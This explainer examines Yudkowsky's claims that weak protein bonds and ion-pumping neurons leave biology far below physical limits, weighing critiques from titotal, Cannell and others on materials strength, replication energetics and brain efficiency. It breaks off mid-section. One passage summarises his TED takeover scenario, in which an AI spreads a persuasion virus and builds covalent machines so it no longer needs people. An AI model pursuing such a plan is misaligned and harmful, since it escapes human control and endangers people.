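# Yudkowsky's argument that weak bonds and wasteful neurons leave biology far from physical limits

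## What did Yudkowsky argue about weak bonds and wasteful neurons?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He is best known for the view that an AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone. As part of his case for that view, he argues that natural selection left living things far below what physics permits. If he is right, a designer free of evolution's constraints could build much better small machines than bacteria and much better thinkers than human brains.

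Yudkowsky's two main examples are proteins and neurons. He points out that weak forces keep proteins in shape, and argues that machines with strong chemical bonds throughout could be tougher and deliver more power for their size. He also points out that neurons move thousands of charged atoms across their membranes for each signal, and concludes that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy for computing as thermodynamics requires.

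The arguments about weak bonds and wasteful neurons are separate, so either could be wrong without affecting the other. Weak bonds do not explain the energy neurons use to signal, since a neuron made of much stronger material would use just as much if it still let charged atoms rush in and then pumped them out. Both arguments rely on the premise that evolution is more limited than engineering. A mutation makes a small change to a design that already works, and it rarely spreads if it makes the organism worse, whereas an engineer can change ten parts at once and discard the prototypes that fail. In the comments on his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) wrote that human engineers have "a much more powerful design space" because they can move through it by abstract thought.

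### Proteins and "static cling"

A covalent bond forms when two atoms share electrons. These bonds are strong. Breaking a mole of them (6 × 10²³ bonds) typically takes hundreds of kilojoules, and around 350 for bonds between two carbon atoms. Cells make a protein by linking amino acids into a chain with covalent bonds. The chain then folds, and it works only in its folded shape.

The fold depends mostly on weaker attractions, called noncovalent forces. In a hydrogen bond, a hydrogen atom with a slight positive charge is attracted to a negatively charged part of a neighbour, with a strength of roughly 10 kilojoules per mole. The hydrophobic effect drives the oily parts of the chain together, away from the surrounding water. Van der Waals forces, the weakest, arise from brief imbalances of charge in neighbouring atoms and have strengths of 0.4 to 4 kilojoules per mole. At body temperature,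 the random motion of molecules carries about 2.6 kilojoules per mole, so heat can break a single van der Waals contact almost at once, but a protein keeps its shape because many weak contacts act together.

Yudkowsky argued that if a bacterium-sized machine had covalent bonds throughout, in a dense network like that of diamond (a design usually called "diamondoid"), its parts would withstand much larger forces before bending or breaking. They could therefore push harder and run faster, so the machine could handle more power per unit of volume, which he calls a higher power density.

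Yudkowsky's wording about weak bonds predates its use in arguments about AI. It appears in his 2008 essay *Dark Side Epistemology*, which describes how one lie forces a person into others. His example is creationism. He writes that to argue plausibly that somebody designed human beings, you would have to lie about the retina, the architecture of the brain, and proteins "bound together by weak van der Waals forces instead of strong covalent bonds". He treats the weak bonds as evidence against a competent designer, and the passage does not discuss what a better designer might build.

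By 2021 Yudkowsky was drawing that further conclusion. That September he answered questions in an online chat with mostly anonymous participants, and his institute, MIRI, published the transcript in November. One participant asked whether he really expected an advanced AI to build "nanosystems", meaning machines with atomically precise parts, or was using them as a stand-in for some unspecified superpower. He replied that the case for nanosystems was even stronger than the case for superintelligence, because one could calculate a lower bound on what they could do.

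Yudkowsky's calculations come from K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised the idea of designed molecular machinery in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked it out in technical detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). In the transcript, Yudkowsky calls the opening chapters of *Nanosystems* mandatory reading for anyone who doubts that there is "plenty of room above biology", and says he has seen no persuasive rebuttal in the decades since it came out. He then mentions van der Waals forces, but only as the kind of reason that could have let a reader of *Engines of Creation* guess the answer before anyone built the detailed model.

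The claim about power density depends on Drexler's engineering, and the comparison of bonds only hints at why that engineering might give the results it does. The comparison also seems to be largely Yudkowsky's own. A critic who checked *Engines of Creation* found no contrast there between van der Waals forces and covalent bonds. Drexler says in the book that biological materials are less durable than metal or diamond, but he also praises the versatility of proteins, and he expected custom-designed ones to be the first step towards his machines.

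Yudkowsky broadened the claim in December 2021, in the comments under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He wrote that much of the advantage of human technology comes from covalent and metallic bonds, while biology "sticks to" ionic bonds (attractions between atoms of opposite charge) and proteins held together by van der Waals forces ("static cling, basically"). Taken literally, this is wrong, because covalent bonds link the whole chain of every protein.

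The argument reached its largest audience in 2023, at the TED conference. Yudkowsky made it in the exchange after his talk, when the host asked him to sketch how an AI could get physical resources; the talk itself, as given in "A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky", has no chemistry in it. He started with a synthetic virus that makes people easier to persuade, moved on to synthetic biology, and then wondered whether an AI might skip that and go straight to "covalently bonded" equivalents of living things. Their parts, he said, would go down "much sharper potential energy gradients" than a folding protein does, which means they would release more energy as they locked into place and take more energy to pull apart. He added that people had already done design work on artificial red blood cells, which would store oxygen in tiny sapphire vessels and hold a hundred times as much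 of it as natural ones. In his takeover scenarios, machines of this general kind let an AI manufacture things itself, so that it no longer needs people to keep it running.

A physicist later criticized the wording as false, and Yudkowsky replied that he meant the weakest joints in a structure, which give way under load.

### Ion pumps and the half-million figure

The argument about neurons comes from a separate debate, over whether the brain's computing power can be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* criticizes that method in an imaginary dialogue. One character is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹³ operations per second and expected computers to match it around 2010. The character who speaks for Yudkowsky replies that such a figure does little to determine the date, because somebody who really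 understood intelligence could build a mind as good as ours with less computation than the brain uses.

One of his reasons is that a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a chip could do one step after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true. He also argues that precise components can imitate noisy ones far more efficiently than the reverse. He then claims that biology "is simply not that efficient", in connection with the passage on ions.

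A resting neuron keeps most of its sodium ions (charged atoms) outside the cell membrane and most of its potassium ions inside. To send a signal, it opens channels in the membrane that let ions through, and a pulse of voltage travels along the axon, the fibre that carries the neuron's signals away. To keep firing, the cell has to put the ions back using proteins called ion pumps. These draw their energy from ATP, the molecule whose breakdown powers most processes in a cell. The most common pump moves three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in for each ATP it uses. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky notes that brains must pump "thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of axon and dendrite" (dendrites are the branches that receive signals). He writes that the resulting computation is "something like half a million times less efficient" than the thermodynamic limit at the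 brain's temperature.

He does not name the limit, but the natural candidate is the one the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Landauer's principle, in the summary given in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), is that erasing a bit of information requires a minimum expenditure of energy. That minimum is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. The body runs at about 310 kelvin, so kT is 4.28 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Multiplying by ln 2, which is 0.693, gives 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. This is a floor for an ideal process that can take as long as it likes. A real device that must finish in a fixed time, with the parts it happens to have, always pays more.

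Yudkowsky contrasts the neuron with ATP synthase, the rotary enzyme that makes most of a cell's ATP. He takes it to be close to 100% efficient, and notes that it is over 1.5 billion years old and a bottleneck for all metabolism. Neurons are younger and, on his figures, far less efficient. The "software" of human general intelligence is much younger still, and he expects it to reach less than 1% of the theoretical maximum. The half-million figure thus supports a broader argument that the less time selection has had to work on something, the further from optimal it will be. The conclusion about software is an extrapolation from two cases and can't be calculated from the efficiency of ion pumps. How much room it would leave above human intelligence is a separate question.

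Yudkowsky also divides the brain's efficiency by that of ATP synthase and gets around two millionths. The arithmetic is correct, but the two efficiencies measure different things. An enzyme's efficiency compares its useful energy output with its energy input. The brain's efficiency, as he uses the term, compares the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit with the energy the tissue actually uses. A motor could therefore waste almost no energy by the enzyme's standard and still be a very poor way to process information.

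ATP synthase is itself a set of folded proteins, held together partly by the forces Yudkowsky compares to static cling. If it wastes almost no energy, then his example shows, perhaps unintentionally, that weak bonds do not have to make a structure wasteful.

### Where half a million could come from

Yudkowsky gives no derivation, energy per signal, count of bits, or reference where he states the figure. The derivation below is a reconstruction that starts by putting the energies from both arguments on one scale. He may have reached the figure another way.

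| At 310 kelvin | Kilojoules per mole | Multiples of kT |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Waals contact | 0.4 to 4 | 0.2 to 1.6 |
| Erasing one bit (Landauer limit) | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Hydrogen bond | about 10 | about 4 |
| Breakdown of ATP in a cell | about 50 | nearly 20 |
| Carbon–carbon covalent bond | about 350 | about 140 |

One ATP yields nearly 20 kT, and erasing one bit takes at least 0.69 kT, so one ATP could power about 28 ideal erasures. If a synaptic event, meaning the arrival of one signal at one junction between neurons and the accompanying ion flow, uses 18,000 ATP, it uses enough energy for 18,000 × 28, or about 504,000, ideal erasures. If the event only erases one bit, the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy.

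At three sodium ions per ATP, 18,000 ATP would pump about 54,000 sodium ions. "Thousands of ions" in one short stretch of fibre would not be enough, since pumping 3,000 of them takes only 1,000 ATP, or 28,000 times the Landauer limit. Reaching half a million times the limit requires adding up many stretches or including the other energy used to run a synapse. The total energy, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per event, is at least roughly comparable to an older estimate. *Energetics of the brain and AI* reports that in 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated that moving a pulse past one node of Ranvier, a gap in the insulation of an axon, takes 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. That is about 1.7 million times the Landauer limit, a little over three times Yudkowsky's ratio.

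So the figure is plausible if one event counts as one bit. The same essay also gives Moravec's estimate of 10¹³ operations per second. At that rate, a brain running on about 20 watts uses 2 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation, and the ratio rises to nearly 700 million. The ratio rises because an operation is defined differently, while the brain's power consumption stays the same.

The definition can also move the ratio the other way. Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has written at length on the brain's efficiency, pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that cells copy DNA for about one ATP per bit, which is only about 28 times the limit by the calculation above. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he quotes the ion-pump passage in full and rejects it, arguing that a synapse does the work of an analog multiplier, which takes far more energy than flipping a simple switch even in the best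 possible hardware.

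## Do weak bonds make living matter weak, and could covalent machines do better?

Whether "static cling" fairly describes a protein depends on the level of structure. The covalent chain is sturdy, and ordinary cooking leaves nearly all of its bonds intact. Weaker forces shape the chain in two stages. First, stretches of it coil into helices or line up side by side as sheets, held together by hydrogen bonds between parts of the backbone. Then the whole chain folds into a compact shape, mostly through the hydrophobic effect. In some proteins, disulfide links, which are covalent bonds between sulfur atoms on different parts of the chain, also hold the fold in place.

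A protein's folded shape is much more fragile than its chain. The folded state of a typical protein is more stable than the unfolded state by a net 20 to 60 kilojoules per mole for the entire molecule, while breaking just one carbon–carbon bond takes about 350. Moderate heat can therefore unfold a protein without breaking its chain, and some proteins refold when they cool.

### The dispute over "static cling"

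In December 2023 a physicist who simulates crystals and writes as titotal collected Yudkowsky's statements about proteins and argued that most of them were false or misleading. He objected mainly to the claim that van der Waals forces hold proteins together "rather than covalent bonds". A reader who knew no chemistry would take this to mean that living things have no covalent bonds. In a diagram of a protein sheet, titotal counted roughly 90% covalent bonds and 10% hydrogen bonds. He also objected to "covalently bonded bacteria", a name Yudkowsky had begun to use for the proposed machines, because ordinary bacteria are already full of covalent bonds. But he did not deny that a machine made entirely of diamond could be stronger than one made of protein, if anybody could build it.

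Yudkowsky replied that a structure is only as strong as its weakest load-bearing joint, so counting bonds misses the point. Steel beams fastened with sticky tape, for example, will fail at the tape. He said he had meant the joints and had never supposed that proteins lack covalent bonds. At least one specialist, a computational protein engineer, had understood him that way. The engineer called the static-cling line factually incorrect but a good analogy, and expected a protein-like molecule with a covalently fixed shape to work over a wider range of temperatures and in more solvents.

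A TED audience could not have guessed that "held together" referred only to the fold, so titotal is right about the wording. The principle about weakest joints is still sound after that correction. The remaining question is whether it gives the right answer for real biological materials.

Yudkowsky described the forces that set a protein's strength as "a hundred times as weak" as the bonds in diamond. A diamond bond is about 90 to 900 times as strong as a van der Waals contact (0.4 to 4 kilojoules per mole) and about 35 times as strong as a hydrogen bond (around 10 kilojoules per mole). His figure is therefore reasonable for the strongest van der Waals contacts but about three times too high for hydrogen bonds, which matter more in most protein folds.

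Bond energy is also an indirect measure of strength, because force breaks a joint, and force depends on how sharply the energy changes with distance. Researchers can measure the breaking force by pulling on single molecules with an atomic force microscope. In experiments in the late 1990s, the folded sections of titin, a muscle protein, unfolded at 150 to 300 piconewtons, while a covalent bond between silicon and carbon broke at about 2,000 piconewtons, roughly ten times the force.

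The gap narrows further when many weak bonds share a load. An organic chemist who wrote to titotal gave the example of pulling one strand out of a piece of Kevlar or collagen. Above a certain length, the strand snaps before it slides out, because the hydrogen bonds along its side are together stronger than the single covalent chain. By energy alone, about 35 hydrogen bonds would match one carbon–carbon bond. The chemist also thought titotal's 90% count was not very informative, because it tallies bond types and leaves out how the bonds share the load, which is what matters.

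The body does not build its load-bearing parts out of loosely folded proteins. Collagen, the main protein of tendon and skin, and keratin, the protein of hair and horn, both have continuous covalent strands with covalent links between them. Bone is the worst fit for the claim that weak bonds make living matter weak, as Yudkowsky himself said. Its mineral is held together by ionic bonds that are individually about as strong as those in diamond. He attributed bone's weakness mainly to its irregular structure and the many internal boundaries along which it can split. If he is right, bond type does not explain the difference between bone and diamond, which was supposed to be the clearest case for the claim.

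### Strength, hardness and toughness

"Stronger" can mean several things. Tensile strength is the pull per unit area that a material withstands before it breaks. Hardness is resistance to denting and scratching. Fracture toughness is resistance to the growth of an existing crack. Diamond scores very differently on the three. The figures below are approximate values from the materials literature, and a dash marks a property with no comparable figure.

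| Material | Tensile strength (gigapascals) | Hardness (gigapascals) | Fracture toughness (megapascals × √metre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense human bone | 0.15 | 0.5 | 2 to 12 |
| Spider dragline silk | 1.1 | – | – |
| Single-crystal diamond | 3 in ordinary pieces, over 90 in tiny needles | 100 | 5 |
| Nanotwinned diamond composite | – | up to 200 | up to 27 |

Diamond is some 200 times as hard as bone but not reliably tougher. A crack runs easily along the flat planes of the crystal, but in bone it has to turn and branch at the internal boundaries that Yudkowsky counted as flaws. Silk's advantage is the energy it absorbs before it breaks. John Gosline's group at the University of British Columbia estimated this at about 160 joules per cubic centimetre for dragline silk, against about 6 for high-tensile steel.

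None of this makes biology unbeatable. In 2020 a group led from Yanshan University in China reported the composite in the last row, a diamond with a fine internal structure of mirrored crystal layers and interlocking grains. It is at least as hard as ordinary diamond and about five times as tough. Since it is also made entirely of carbon, the improvement comes from its internal structure. Much of the toughness of bone and shell comes from their internal structure too.

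Large diamonds break early because they contain flaws, but Yudkowsky is interested in machines the size of bacteria, so tiny diamond needles matter more for his argument. In 2018 a team from City University of Hong Kong, MIT and other institutions bent diamond needles a few hundred nanometres thick. The best stretched by about 9% and withstood stresses of 89 to 98 gigapascals, close to the theoretical limit and more than eighty times the strength of silk. One physicist in the discussion of titotal's criticism guessed that an ideal carbon composite would beat the best biological materials by less than a factor of ten. That may well hold for a large object that has to survive cracks, but the needles suggest a much bigger advantage in strength for a flawless part less than a micrometre across.

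### Why nothing alive is made of diamond

Such parts may be possible and useful even though evolution did not produce them. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection could not reach them. Every protein is a slightly altered copy of an earlier one. When weak attractions determine a protein's shape, a small mutation often gives a slightly different shape that still does something, and selection can work on it. Strong bonds make a molecule fold along a more rigidly fixed path, so fewer small changes lead to another working design. In his terms, simple mutations connect designs with "shallow energy gradients" more densely than designs with steep ones. An engineer can reach the poorly connected designs by changing several things at once.

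He illustrates this with the wheel. A freely turning wheel and its bearing are useless without each other, so both have to evolve together. Yudkowsky knew of only three cases in which this had happened, including ATP synthase and the flagellum, the rotating tail that many bacteria use to swim. He suggests that an enzyme for making diamond might need three such coincidences. Even then, the first speck of diamond would probably appear where strength made no difference, since unbreakable bones do little for an animal whose muscles tear first.

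The wheels also show that evolution can get past this kind of obstacle. A leading hypothesis is that the two halves of ATP synthase began as separate machines with separate jobs and later joined. The rarity of wheels is still evidence that they are hard to evolve, but the difficulty is less absolute than the simple story of wheel and bearing implies.

Disulfide links are a better test because evolution can reach them easily. A protein needs only two cysteines (the amino acid that carries the sulfur) in the right places, and engineers add such pairs to help proteins tolerate heat. Hair has many of these links, but most proteins that work inside cells have few or none. This is partly because the chemistry inside a cell tends to break them, but cells could presumably have evolved a different chemistry if stiffer proteins had been worth having. It seems that evolution could often have made proteins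 stronger, but the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

That fits titotal's rival explanation, which is that weak bonds are useful. An enzyme has to grip a molecule, help it react and then let go of the product. A rough calculation shows how much the grip matters. At temperature T, heat frees a molecule from a hold of energy E at a rate of about

rate ≈ (kT/h) × exp(−E/RT)

where h is Planck's constant and R is the gas constant. At body temperature kT/h is about 6 × 10¹² per second and RT is 2.6 kilojoules per mole. A grip of 50 kilojoules per mole lasts about 40 microseconds. A grip of 350 would last around 10⁴⁶ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Enzymes do sometimes bond covalently to the molecules they work on, but then they need a second reaction to break the bond again.

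Weak points also make repair easier. A cell can cut a damaged protein into amino acids and reuse them. Diamond has no such weak points, and dismantling a broken part atom by atom would be slow and take a lot of energy.

The case for flexibility has limits, as the organic chemist pointed out. Some small catalysts are rigid and covalent throughout and still release their products, though they are generally less active than enzymes. Extra stiffness can even improve a catalyst if the stiff parts do not get in the way. Drexler's designs also pull molecules away mechanically instead of relying on heat to free them. So the usefulness of weak bonds explains why a machine that works by random collisions in water would have them, but it is a poor reason to think that a frame or a bearing needs them. Yudkowsky's explanation is more plausible for those parts.

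### Strength is not energy efficiency

Jacob Cannell's objection is about energy. He writes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that cells "copy DNA using near minimal energy" and are just as efficient at rearranging matter in general. He calls biology Pareto-optimal in this respect, meaning that no feature could be improved without making another worse, and concludes that no designer, however intelligent, will make tiny replicating machines that are significantly more efficient. Diamond's strength doesn't answer this objection, because a stiffer arm may use the same energy to do the same job.

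His claim about copying can be checked against *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017), which treats making a protein as writing a string in an alphabet of 20 letters. Picking one amino acid out of 20 reduces entropy by ln 20, so it takes at least kT ln 20 of energy, or 1.24 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. A ribosome, the molecular machine that builds the chain, uses 4 ATP per amino acid, or 3.17 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 26 times the minimum. DNA has four letters, so its minimum is kT ln 4 per letter. Cells use 12 ATP per letter, which Kempes and colleagues found is 165 times the minimum.

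These ratios are calculated from known ATP use, not from measured heat, and they depend on what is counted. Each letter of DNA carries two bits, so 12 ATP per letter is 6 per bit. Cannell counted about one per bit, which is close to what the joining step alone uses. If every building block counts as distinguishable from every other, the theoretical minimum for DNA rises tenfold and the ratio falls to about 16. Cells therefore use somewhere between ten and a few hundred times the minimum energy to build their molecules. That is very efficient compared with computers, but it leaves more room for improvement than "near minimal" suggests.

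The physicist Jeremy England provides better support for Cannell. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), he derived a minimum for the heat that a self-copying system gives off. He reasoned that a process can run forwards reliably only if it releases enough heat to make the reverse unlikely. For a bacterium, the reverse would be a new cell falling apart into the nutrients it came from. Using a division time of 20 minutes and a lifetime of 600 years for each link in a protein chain, England got a minimum of about 75 kT per link, plus at most 10 kT for the change in internal entropy. The gut bacterium *E. coli* gives off about 220 kT per link, less than three times the minimum.

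The two calculations give different results because they use different minimums. The ribosome's 4 ATP come to about 77 kT, which looks wasteful compared with the 3 kT needed for choosing among 20 letters alone, but close to ideal compared with England's 85 kT, which also includes the energy needed for speed and durability. His formula also implies that sturdier machines need more energy to copy. Links that lasted a million times longer would raise the minimum by about a third.

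England's bound may not hold. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, extended it from one replicator to a population of any size. The minimum heat per copy then rises without limit, with the logarithm of the population, although making one more copy releases only a finite amount of heat. He concludes that no replicator can both multiply at a fixed rate per head and decay at a fixed rate back into its original ingredients. Real bacteria decay into other waste products, and the rate of that decay does not bound the heat of growth. If Kolchinsky is right, the factor of three does not measure how close *E. coli* comes to a physical limit.

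Even if Cannell were right about energy, he would have ruled out only improvements in energy efficiency. In an earlier discussion of his work, a commenter pointed out that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries passengers. Yudkowsky's claim about materials similarly mostly concerns the forces and power that a machine of a given size could handle, rather than its energy efficiency.

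### What anyone has built

Making diamondoid parts to a design would require mechanosynthesis, in which a machine holds reactive molecules in exact positions so that the chosen covalent bonds form. This is difficult because a tool has to bond to a carbon atom to carry it and then release it to the workpiece, a problem that enzymes avoid. In 2023 titotal wrote that attempts had "completely stalled". Yudkowsky had begun to avoid the word "diamondoid" because it led people to object that nobody knew how to assemble a diamond lattice this way.

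The work has since progressed, mainly at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) presented the method behind it. The co-authors include Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who have worked on the theory of diamond mechanosynthesis for decades. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a surface and can push atoms around, but the operator rarely knows how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. In the inverted version, molecules of known structure sit on the surface and act as the tools, and the probe carries the silicon to be worked on.

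In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used this method to place carbon atoms, two at a time, at chosen sites on silicon (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). The tool molecules released their carbon at reactive spots that the team had prepared in the hydrogen layer covering the silicon. A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) described adding carbon to bare silicon and removing silicon atoms from it, which produced several previously unreported structures. There has therefore been progress on the first hurdle since titotal described it, because a tool can now carry carbon to a chosen place and release it.

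Automation is advancing separately. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that manipulates individual molecules but does not build diamond.

The CBN experiments put small carbon structures on silicon but did not build up a diamond lattice layer by layer. Nobody has yet made a diamondoid gear or bearing by mechanosynthesis, let alone a device that makes more devices. Speed is another obstacle. A cubic micrometre of diamond, about the volume of a bacterium, contains 1.8 × 10¹¹ atoms, and a single tool that placed one atom per second would need more than 5,000 years to finish it. Drexler proposes using enormous numbers of tools in parallel, which machines of the same kind would have to build. The high power density that Yudkowsky takes from *Nanosystems* will remain a calculation until somebody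 makes a moving part and runs it.

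## How close does the brain come to the physical limits of computing?

Jacob Cannell argues that no computer of the brain's size and kind could do much better on the same energy. The energy argument in his essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022) starts from the Landauer limit, which is about 0.019 electronvolts per bit at body temperature (one electronvolt, or eV, is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt). Cannell argues that a working computer always needs much more than this, and he calculates a minimum for the brain by adding up the energy needed for reliable bits, wires and synapses.

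### Cannell's energy budget

A computer has to protect its bits from heat. It can do so by putting an energy barrier between the state that stands for 0 and the state that stands for 1. Random motion still carries a bit across a barrier of height E with a probability of about

p ≈ exp(−E/kT)

At body temperature kT is 0.027 eV, so a barrier of 0.1 eV fails about once in 40 attempts and a barrier of 1 eV about once in 2 × 10¹⁶. (Cannell gives an error rate of 10⁻²⁵ for 1 eV, but by the same calculation that rate would require a barrier of about 1.5 eV.) Neurons and today's chips dissipate a signal's energy after using it, so in Cannell's account each bit uses as much energy as the height of its barrier. He puts this at 0.1 eV for an unreliable bit and 1 eV for a reliable one, roughly 5 to 50 times the Landauer limit.

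Wires pay that cost over and over. Cannell pictures a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which passes the bit to the next and loses the bit's energy in doing so. The brain has about a billion metres of axons and dendrites, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, carrying some 10 bits per second. At 10⁻¹⁹ joules (a little under 1 eV) per bit per nanometre, the wiring needs

10¹⁸ × 10 × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt

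or about 0.1 watts if the bits are less reliable.

The last use of energy is the synaptic operation itself. Cannell treats it as an analog multiplication of the incoming signal by the strength of the connection, in which an amount of charge represents a number. With N charge carriers, that amount fluctuates randomly by about √N, so telling apart the 256 levels of an 8-bit number takes roughly 256², or 65,000, carriers. Cannell's fuller formula gives about 100,000. At 0.1 eV per carrier and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, the brain's synapses need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

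Wiring and synapses together then need at least 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell compares this with a 10-watt budget for the brain and concludes that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size. A smaller computer would have shorter wires, so he puts the brain "within a few" orders of magnitude of the limit for a computer of any size.

### Two readings of the same energy

Cannell's minimum for a synaptic operation, a hundred thousand carriers at 0.1 eV each, comes to 10,000 eV, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. That is about 540,000 times the Landauer limit, which is roughly the excess that Yudkowsky considers waste. Neither man's essay includes this calculation. The two can agree about how much energy a synaptic operation uses and still disagree about whether it could use less.

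Yudkowsky and Cannell argued about this in spring 2023, in comments under the announcement of a prize for checking Cannell's claims. Yudkowsky asked how a process with so many irreversible steps could be anywhere near the limit. Besides the ion pumping, he pointed to the roughly 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules that carry each spike across a synapse and that the cell must then collect. He couldn't see why a multiplication accurate to two decimal places should need all these steps.

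Cannell answered that a synapse stores a weight, multiplies the incoming signal by it, passes on the result and adjusts the weight based on experience. He estimated that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more, each with its own wiring, to do the same work. Yudkowsky replied that none of this explained the 10,000-fold redundancy. Cannell then said he was not certain that synapses were as efficient as physically possible, only that they struck a reasonable balance between energy, size and speed.

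They did settle a smaller point. Yudkowsky had taken the essay to imply that graphics chips (GPUs) were also near the limit of what is possible. Cannell pointed out that a GPU uses about 10⁻¹¹ joules to fetch one 8-bit number from its external memory. Doing that 10¹⁴ times a second would take a kilowatt, a hundred times the power the brain uses. Yudkowsky accepted that he had misread that part of the essay.

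Cannell's minimum depends heavily on his choice of eight bits, because each extra bit of precision quadruples the number of carriers. In the measurements he cites, the average synapse is closer to five bits. By the simple rule above, five bits takes about 1,000 carriers, which lowers the energy to about 5,000 times the Landauer limit. Cannell defends his choice by arguing that the most precise synapses dominate the total, and that learning needs more precise weights than using what has been learned.

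But a synapse can have a finely graded weight and still apply it imprecisely. Many synapses in the cortex release no transmitter for most of the spikes that reach them, so a single use of the weight is less precise than an 8-bit multiplication. Yudkowsky seems right to suspect redundancy to that extent. Some of the ions are needed, though, to amplify the signal enough to change the voltage of a much larger dendrite.

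Another commenter doubted that counting multiplications measures useful work. Simulating the particles in a box of gas might take 10¹⁵ operations per second, but nobody would say that the gas performs them. Cannell considered this a question about the brain's software, separate from the efficiency of the brain's parts.

### What real neurons spend

The standard estimate of how brain tissue uses energy comes from the neuroscientists David Attwell and Simon Laughlin, who in 2001 used measurements of single cells to add up the ion flows in rodent cortex. They estimated that one spike, with everything it sets off, uses about 7 × 10⁸ ATP molecules. Divided among a neuron's roughly 8,000 synapses, that is nearly 90,000 ATP per synapse, or about 2.5 million times the Landauer limit. This is around five times what either Yudkowsky's ratio or Cannell's minimum would suggest, although it includes energy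 used by the axon as well as the synapse. A factor of five is consistent with Cannell's "one order of magnitude" if his minimum is right.

William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the energy of the human cortex differently in 2021. They assigned 0.1 watts to computing, meaning the combining of inputs inside a neuron, and 3.5 watts to communication. They also found that a neuron computes about 10⁸ times less efficiently than the best possible, a much larger gap than Yudkowsky's. They counted the information in a neuron's output, after the neuron has combined thousands of inputs, whereas Cannell counts a multiplication at every synapse.

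The brain's total power is a poor guide to how much it computes, because some of the energy goes to other things. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), said that most of what produces entropy in the brain, such as cell maintenance, has nothing to do with computing. He also said that the signal to kick a leg, for example, carries very little information for the energy its nerves burn.

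### Does a reliable bit have to cost 1 eV?

A commenter who writes as DaemonicSigil published the first detailed rebuttal, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). DaemonicSigil accepts that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier but denies that erasing the bit must waste the barrier's energy. A machine could recover most of that energy, and the laws of physics require it to lose only kT ln 2. Cannell replied that every conventional computer does lose all of the barrier's energy, and that his sources support this.

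DaemonicSigil then simulated the process in *time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023). A particle starts in one of two states with a high barrier between them. The machine gradually lowers the barrier, recovering energy, then slowly raises one side until the particle has almost certainly moved to the other. This erased the bit with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ and used about 0.8 kT of energy, compared with about 20 kT for the simpler method of forcing the particle over the barrier. It was slow, taking about 1,200 times the typical interval between the particle's random jumps.

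Cannell objected that moving the barrier reliably must use energy. DaemonicSigil answered that the barrier follows the same schedule whatever the bit's value, so moving it creates no new information to erase. Michael Frank, a leading researcher on reversible computing whom both sides had cited, later commented that his figure of about 1 eV applied to conventional designs that discard the signal energy, and that more complicated methods could in theory come closer to kT ln 2. He added that these methods generally take longer and that most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the controls. DaemonicSigil was therefore right about the physics, but Cannell's figure is fair for the machines people build.

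The disagreement over multiplication has the same source. DaemonicSigil pointed out that a computer doesn't have to multiply in analog form. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs to erase at most their 16 bits, at about 0.02 eV each, so its minimum is under 0.32 eV. Cannell called this nonsense because it ignored the energy needed to make bits reliable and the wiring of any real multiplier. A digital multiplier also produces many intermediate bits, and a conventional chip erases them all. Only a machine that clears them reversibly, without erasing information, could approach 0.32 eV.

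| | Energy (eV) | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, ideally | 0.019 | 1 |
| Digital 8-bit multiplication, DaemonicSigil's minimum | 0.32 | 17 |
| One reliable bit in a conventional computer | 1 | 54 |
| Analog 8-bit multiplication, Cannell's minimum | 10,000 | 540,000 |
| One synapse's share of a spike in rodent cortex | about 44,000 | about 2.5 million |

### Wires and cables

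Cannell's account of wires held up less well. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained in physics, objected to it in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). He notes that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, since the Earth carries all its stored data around the Sun using practically none. He also argues that a metal wire doesn't copy a bit from tile to tile, because in a short wire on a chip the voltage rises along the whole length at virtually the same time.

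What costs energy, in Byrnes's account, is charging the wire against its surroundings. On average this takes

E = ½CV²

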